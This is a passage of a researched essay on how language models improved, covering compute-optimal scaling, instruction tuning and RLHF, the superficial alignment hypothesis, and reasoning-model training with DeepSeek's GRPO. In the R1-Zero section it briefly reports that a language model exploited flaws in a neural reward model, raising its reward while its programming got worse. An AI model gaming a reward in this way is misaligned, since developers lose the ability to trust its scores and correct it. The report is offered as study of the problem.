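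These developers are not repeating OpenAI's mistake in the other direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model.

Under the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed more than about 2.5 trillion tokens for users.

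Developers have another reason to prefer small models if they plan to let a model attempt each problem many times, since each attempt takes less compute on a smaller model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows that training far past the ratio makes the best use of compute when developers budget for training and repeated attempts together.

### Measurement before theory

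Theory suggested the three-part shape of DeepMind's formula, and results for much simpler networks and for gradient descent suggested that both exponents might be about one half. The researchers' fit gave 0.34 and 0.28 instead. They could not have derived the right ratio of text to parameters from what anyone knew in 2022, so they had to train hundreds of models to find it.

Theorists have since partly explained why model size and data should grow equally. Porian and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that derive this result in simplified settings. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives it from a formula in which both penalties shrink as a cube root, and finds good agreement with DeepMind's data. In that account, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still depends on two coefficients, and the paper's subtitle calls for researchers to start understanding them.

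The measurements could have been made with less compute than DeepMind used. One full set of the experiments by Porian and colleagues took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and their models were about as large as those in OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could probably have found the right rule in 2020 with more careful experiments. But Porian and colleagues already knew which answer to look for. The problems they fixed all shrink as models grow, so DeepMind's larger experiments made the answer easier to find without knowing what had gone wrong.

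The Chinchilla paper showed developers how to get a better model for the same money, a clear case of new knowledge of the method. It showed them much less about what that model would be able to do. The Chinchilla model beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, and the paper's formula does not predict which subjects would improve.

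## Instruction tuning and human feedback (2017 to 2022): new ability or access to old ability

A model can predict text very well and still not do what its user asks. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 receives a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It continues with three more requests for stories about other characters. This is a reasonable prediction because writing prompts often appear in lists. Users could get better results by wording a prompt so that the answer they wanted was its most likely continuation, but that took skill. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers developed two kinds of post-training that made this skill much less necessary.

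### Training on instructions

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained model on tasks that begin with an instruction in ordinary language. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and judging whether a film review is positive, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They then trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the combined data and called it FLAN.

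The researchers grouped the datasets by type of task and left the type they wanted to test out of training, to find out whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general. For example, the model they tested on whether one statement follows from another had not been trained on any task of that kind. With the best wording of each instruction, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. When the researchers trained on the same inputs and answers without the instructions, the model did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks.

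The tuning took very little compute. It processed about 250 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining text. It improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity learning the training tasks. Tuning also did little for tasks that were already written as a passage to complete, where FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven. If tuning had made the model better at the tasks themselves, one would expect it to help there too.

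### Training on human judgements

Most of FLAN's datasets had answers that a program could score. But about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or the answer to a question. No simple program can tell whether a story is good, but people can say which of two stories they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons as training data. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

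First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors wrote themselves.

The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. From these pairs a second network with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score $r$. Its training minimised

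$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer in the pair and $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If both answers have the same score, the probability is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the penalty is 1.31.

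In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. PPO maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability from the model that had only imitated demonstrations, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of two corrections.

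The $\beta$ term penalises the model for drifting away from the earlier model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty for that answer is $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. OpenAI needed this penalty because the reward model only approximates what the contractors would say, and a language model that optimised the score without restraint could end up giving answers that score well but that no person would like. The $\gamma$ term, which contains the second average, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Adding it reversed much of that decline, but not all of it.

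### What the raters preferred

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples of following instructions. They preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on FLAN's datasets 78% of the time.

In the best-known result, raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many. OpenAI had pretrained both on the same number of tokens, so pretraining the smaller model took less than a hundredth of the compute.

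| Stage, for the 175-billion-parameter model | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Most of the raters had also produced the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it matched their own taste. OpenAI checked this with a second group of contractors who had contributed nothing to the training, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. Many of the test prompts also came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The raters were still a narrow group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and two of them judging the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time.

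A preference for the small model also doesn't mean it was more capable than GPT-3. It was better at giving people what they asked for, but it still had the knowledge of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. On a test of truthfulness, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size.

### A method from safety research

RLHF began as an attempt to make AI safer. In reinforcement learning, a designer normally has to write a formula for the reward, and for a task like scrambling an egg, a formula that looks right may reward the wrong behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected this difficulty to the broader worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from people's values. In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better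 clip. A network learned a reward from these choices. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula.

Few parts of the method were new. The rule that turns a difference in scores into a probability comes from a 1952 statistical model and resembles the Elo rating system in chess. Several groups had already trained systems on human ratings or comparisons. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks while requiring only a practical amount of human time. Their system needed feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

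Paul Christiano, the first author, wanted to apply the method to language. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that a colleague helped him build a prototype with LSTM language models in mid-2017, and that it "didn't look promising enough to scale up". A team at OpenAI finished its first project with human feedback on language models in 2019, in parallel with GPT-2. Christiano expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble eventually, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions. He worked on it partly to get other researchers interested in fixing such problems.

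By the time Christiano assessed the effects of his work, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback that reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Safety researchers were arguing over whether one of their own methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI on feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also argued that if it had been held back, people would have underestimated the models for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed.

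A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter also said that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on good dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

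The two sides disagreed most about that last claim, and both had poor evidence. Christiano compared two successive OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and judged the difference modest. Other commenters noted that the models might also have had different pretraining data. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, as an example of how badly a product could turn out without RLHF, but this relied on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

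InstructGPT allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI also tested a model trained only to imitate demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time, which is strong evidence against imitation working nearly as well, at least with the methods of early 2022. Human feedback improved the product, but raters also clearly preferred the imitation-trained model to GPT-3, so a company could still have sold a model trained without human feedback.

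Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they began. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by 2 to 5%, and estimated that without its release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Others have since judged the effect of safety research more harshly. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even slightly earlier progress can matter a lot if each advance speeds up the next. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work is well intentioned but speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. *What just happened?* goes further, arguing that alignment researchers contributed so much to the past decade's advances that the distinction between their work and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

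### Knowledge the model already had

Both sides of that argument could agree that RLHF made models more useful, but it is less clear whether it gave them new abilities. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) proposed that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The share of compute is weak evidence, because a small amount of well-chosen training might teach a lot. Better evidence is that InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its training included very little of either. GPT-3 could do both too, but it was less reliable and needed more careful prompting. It answered one of the researchers' code questions correctly about half the time.

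*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made this view testable. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training. The researchers, most of them at Meta, collected 1,000 examples, mainly from question-and-answer websites and their own writing. They then trained a 65-billion-parameter model on them without reinforcement learning.

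Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. In 65% of cases, they rated its answers as equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In smaller experiments, more varied prompts and better answers helped, while more examples of the same kind did not. Adding 30 hand-written dialogues to the training data greatly improved LIMA's ability to hold a conversation.

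These results suggest that a strong pretrained model needs little training to act like an assistant. They give less support to the claim about capabilities, because most of the prompts asked for things like advice, plans and stories. When readers compare two answers to such a prompt, they notice style much more easily than gaps in ability. Even so, raters judged GPT-4's answer strictly better 57% of the time.

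Later critics looked at harder tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) found that performance on many tasks keeps rising well beyond a small number of examples. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted knowledge as superficial if changing only the network's last layer could bring it out. By that definition, school-level mathematics needed more than superficial knowledge.

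Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, traced much of this disagreement to vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replaced them with a measure of information:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with parameters $\theta$. A program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a list of changes to the parameters. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

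On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models tested initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of text. This is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

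But the programs got much longer near the top of the range. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4%. That is roughly the size of the entire model at two bytes per parameter. After the developers' own post-training, the same model could score 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely helped. Post-training had therefore made good performance easy to reach, as the hypothesis suggests, but it had also raised the score 24 points above the best the researchers could get from the pretrained model. Part of this gain may come from practice, since the post-training data included GSM8K training problems. The researchers may also have missed shorter programs, because no general method can calculate the true minimum.

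The measure also doesn't count the work it takes to find a program. A short prompt that unlocks an ability is little use to someone who doesn't know it. Having contractors rank answers to tens of thousands of prompts may be a practical way to search for something that would fit in a few kilobytes.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from the network's internal numbers. Given true and false statements, some containing a "not", the probes identified the true ones almost perfectly in every model. Several of the pretrained models still gave poor answers when asked, and post-training corrected them by connecting information already in the network to the answer.

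Post-training could also make answers worse. Probes could separate human from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own judgements were poor, and on average post-training reduced their ability to tell the two apart. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, its answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages, but it began to mix up human and AI writing in chat messages. These results fit the idea that post-training mainly changes how a model uses what it has learned. But "superficial" is misleading if it implies that only the final layers change, because some of the important changes were in the early and middle layers.

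The hypothesis is therefore mostly right about knowledge for the training done in 2022. It is less certain for later post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Cheap to add, but only to a strong model

This training largely brought out abilities the pretrained model already had, as expected on the no-insight reading, but it doesn't follow that more compute would have had the same effect. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had more than a hundred times the pretraining compute. A larger GPT-3 would have been even better at predicting web pages, but that was not quite what customers wanted.

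The compute-equivalent gain was more than a hundredfold when measured by raters' preferences, but close to zero or slightly negative when measured by reading comprehension. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on how to count improvements, reasonably lists RLHF among the important changes that can't be expressed as greater efficiency.

The ideas reading has a problem too, because the idea was nearly useless without a strong pretrained model. Christiano's prototype failed in 2017, and FLAN's method made models below a certain size perform worse. InstructGPT worked with 1.3 billion parameters, but this does not necessarily contradict FLAN's results. OpenAI measured how well people liked answers to prompts similar to those in training, while Wei and colleagues measured FLAN's accuracy on types of task it had not been trained on. A small model could well improve on the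 first measure and not on the second.

The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, which was little compared with GPT-3's training but nearly three times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-2.

The developers knew they needed some such method because predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from helping a user, but they had to find many of the details by experiment. By the usual measure, loss on held-out demonstrations, the imitation step should have stopped after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues continued for 16 passes because the raters preferred the results. Zhou and colleagues also found that loss was a poor guide to the quality of answers, and chose between versions of LIMA by reading the answers each version produced.

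Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but measuring honesty would have required comparing the model's answers with its beliefs. They called the model "a big black box" whose beliefs they couldn't infer, so they tested whether its statements were true instead.

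## Reasoning models (2024 to 2026): old ideas that waited for strong models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. o1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make those steps more likely to end in a correct answer. OpenAI kept the details secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and described its training, so outsiders know far more about DeepSeek's version of the method.

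Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a reward model to score answers. But if a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program must pass a set of tests, ordinary software can check the result instead. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, to find out how far reinforcement learning could go without any examples of good reasoning. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. They skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions because they suspected it would limit what the model could discover (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The prompt told the model to reason first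 and then answer, but not how to reason.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. A program checked the answer by comparing it with the known one or, for code, by running it against test cases. The quality of the reasoning didn't affect the reward.

Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for these tasks because a language model can learn to exploit their flaws. They saw this happen when they used a neural reward model to reward helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contest problems.

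The training algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers (16 for R1-Zero), and the program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages for a group of four answers that all follow the required format.

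| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to penalise |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on the model. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from it.

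The program then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Once a good answer has become more likely by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, increasing its probability further doesn't raise $J$. This keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. The last term penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model, as in InstructGPT, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

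R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. The average human competitor in this high school contest scores 37.8%. The January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gave a final score of 71.0%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and the most common answer counts. Their results on several other tests also match, so DeepSeek probably used the same model but measured the average differently.

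During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was rare early in training and became much more common after step 8,000. The researchers presented this as a spontaneous "aha moment", but a higher limit on answer length may explain part of the change. At step 8,200 they doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy then jumped.

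R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at tasks such as writing. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added training on examples of readable reasoning and on general tasks, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly more than R1-Zero, but followed instructions much better.

Training R1-Zero used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $202,000, excluding earlier experiments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the training run at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Its share of the arithmetic was probably even smaller, because chips do fewer calculations per hour when they generate text one token at a time.

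### Where the parts came from

Nearly everything in this procedure existed before 2024. The central idea is the policy gradient, which Ronald Williams described in 1992. A program tries something, observes the reward $r$, and changes the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $b$ is a baseline that represents an ordinary result. GRPO uses the average reward of the group as the baseline and adds the division by the standard deviation, the limit on each update and the penalty for drift.

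PPO, the 2017 algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, estimates the baseline with a second network of about the same size as the language model. This network has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard when the model may later notice a mistake and start again. GRPO leaves this network out, which saves a lot of memory and computation. But when Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO came close to GRPO once they tuned one of PPO's settings. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also found only slight differences among six algorithms, including these two. GRPO made the training cheaper and simpler, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary.

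The practice of writing out intermediate steps came from chain-of-thought prompting. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more problems when their prompts contain worked solutions. Other researchers soon got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Later work found that larger models benefit more from chain-of-thought prompting.

STaR, also from 2022, turned this into a training method. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and the model trains only on those before trying again. DeepSeek's method is close to this. The main difference is that GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, also makes wrong answers less likely.

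DeepSeek also tried more elaborate methods, but the simpler one worked better at scale, as in Sutton's examples. It tried rewarding each correct step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or to judge automatically whether one was right. It also tried the tree search that DeepMind had used in AlphaGo. A text has far more possible continuations than a Go position has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to evaluate unfinished solutions well enough to guide the search.

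### Why the parts paid off only in 2024

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning needed a strong starting model comes from DeepSeek's failures with smaller models. Guo and colleagues first tried it on a model with 7 billion parameters and on one with 16 billion that uses only part of its network on each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

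One reason may be that GRPO needs the model to succeed occasionally. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, R1-Zero's average at the start, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.6%. With 32 questions per step, the model would then produce a correct answer about once every two steps.

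Theory also supports this. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already produces good answers often enough. Even then, it may fail. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found problems that models failed to learn even though training rewarded their correct attempts.

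Small models can learn to reason by imitating another model's solutions. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A second copy, trained to imitate solutions written by R1, a technique called distillation, scored 72.6%. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 28.9% by imitating R1, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The smaller models therefore had more trouble discovering good reasoning by trial and error than carrying it out.

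Size is only a rough measure of a model's strength. DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 training steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Extra pretraining on mathematics seems to have made up for the model's small size.

This experiment also addressed a suspicion that R1-Zero had learned its habits from the pretraining text of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. That text included a lot of written reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B a month before o1 came out, so it can't have been trained on o1's answers, but it could still have learned from solutions that earlier chatbots had written.

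These results mostly fit the no-insight reading, but compute alone doesn't explain the timing. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out 18 months before o1. If that was enough in late 2024, a lack of pretraining compute probably didn't hold the method back in 2023. Some of the delay may have come from waiting for better training text and cheaper generation of long answers. It may also have taken time for anyone to try the simple method on a large enough scale.

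Nobody has measured how the value of reinforcement learning changes with the size of the base model as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Forethought thinks it very likely grows with scale but calls the evidence suggestive. The effect is hard to isolate because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training, each of which can affect the result. Its greatest benefit may also be on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

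### How much pretraining it replaced

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute, read off the compute that matched o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across two mathematics tests and several other pairs of models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the models.

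Compute grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth. Ho and Berg suggest that the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the transformer contradicts this. They put its gain far above tenfold even at 2017 compute levels and found that it grows with scale, though they measured loss on ordinary text.

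The estimate of ten is rough. Ho and Berg had to guess which models shared a starting point. For example, o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Their curve also counts some improvements from better pretraining methods as gains from compute, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. And there may not be enough text to give a frontier model ten or a hundred times the pretraining.

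They also found that about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. For example, reasoning models were barely better than other models at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks and the tasks used in this kind of training both tend to have answers that are easy to check, so the average benchmark gain may overstate the gain on ordinary work.

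Part of the gain comes from giving the model more compute when it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off. Ho and Berg compared both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. They found that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally to the gain.

But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One can correct for this by extrapolating the newer model's scores down to the length of the older model's answers. The gap that remains is the gain from training alone. The table shows the results in percentage points.

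| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The exact shares depend on a straight line fitted to a few points, and scores can't follow a straight line all the way to 100%. Still, most of the improvement clearly came with longer answers. On MATH, the longest reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, which users pay for every time they run the model. Much of this gain is still due to training, which taught the model to use the extra tokens well.

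Progress on a broad range of tests also sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and its data show a 40% acceleration from October 2024. The timing roughly fits the rise of reasoning models, although o1 came out five months after the change in the index. Epoch AI cautions that its estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable. Other changes in the same period could also have contributed.

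### New skills or more reliable old ones

Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

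The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems that involve images.

To see how this can happen, suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

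| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training nearly triples the average score on a single attempt, but the model loses the ability to solve the second problem.

A model given hundreds of attempts could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that the base models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at least one solution used correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

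They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though this test used only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at choosing among kinds of reasoning it already has. Distillation, by contrast, enabled a model to solve problems that the base model couldn't.

Yue and colleagues studied open models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the result. Other researchers soon reported that it could. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. ProRL used several techniques, including periodic resets, to keep such long training stable.

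Later studies explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were slightly beyond what the model could reliably do. Pretraining has often heavily covered the tasks in standard mathematics and programming tests, which would explain the results from Tsinghua.

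Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show how practice on easy steps can make hard problems solvable. They invented unfamiliar systems of algebra, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on problems that needed two to five. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and the errors are independent, its chance of solving a five-step problem is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, the chance is $0.7^5$, or 17%. The models learned to solve multi-step problems they had almost never solved before, and their success rates closely followed the product of the single-step rates. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward.

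Whether this is a new skill depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues say it is, because they count a problem as beyond a model if extensive sampling finds no solution. But at a success rate of 0.24%, 128 attempts have about a 27% chance of including a correct one, and thousands of attempts are nearly certain to include one. Someone who counts everything the base model could ever produce as already known would say that training added nothing. The difference between 0.24% and 17% still matters a great deal to a user who wants an answer on the first attempt.

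In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, especially in mathematics, accuracy on one attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved before training, that share rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contest problems.

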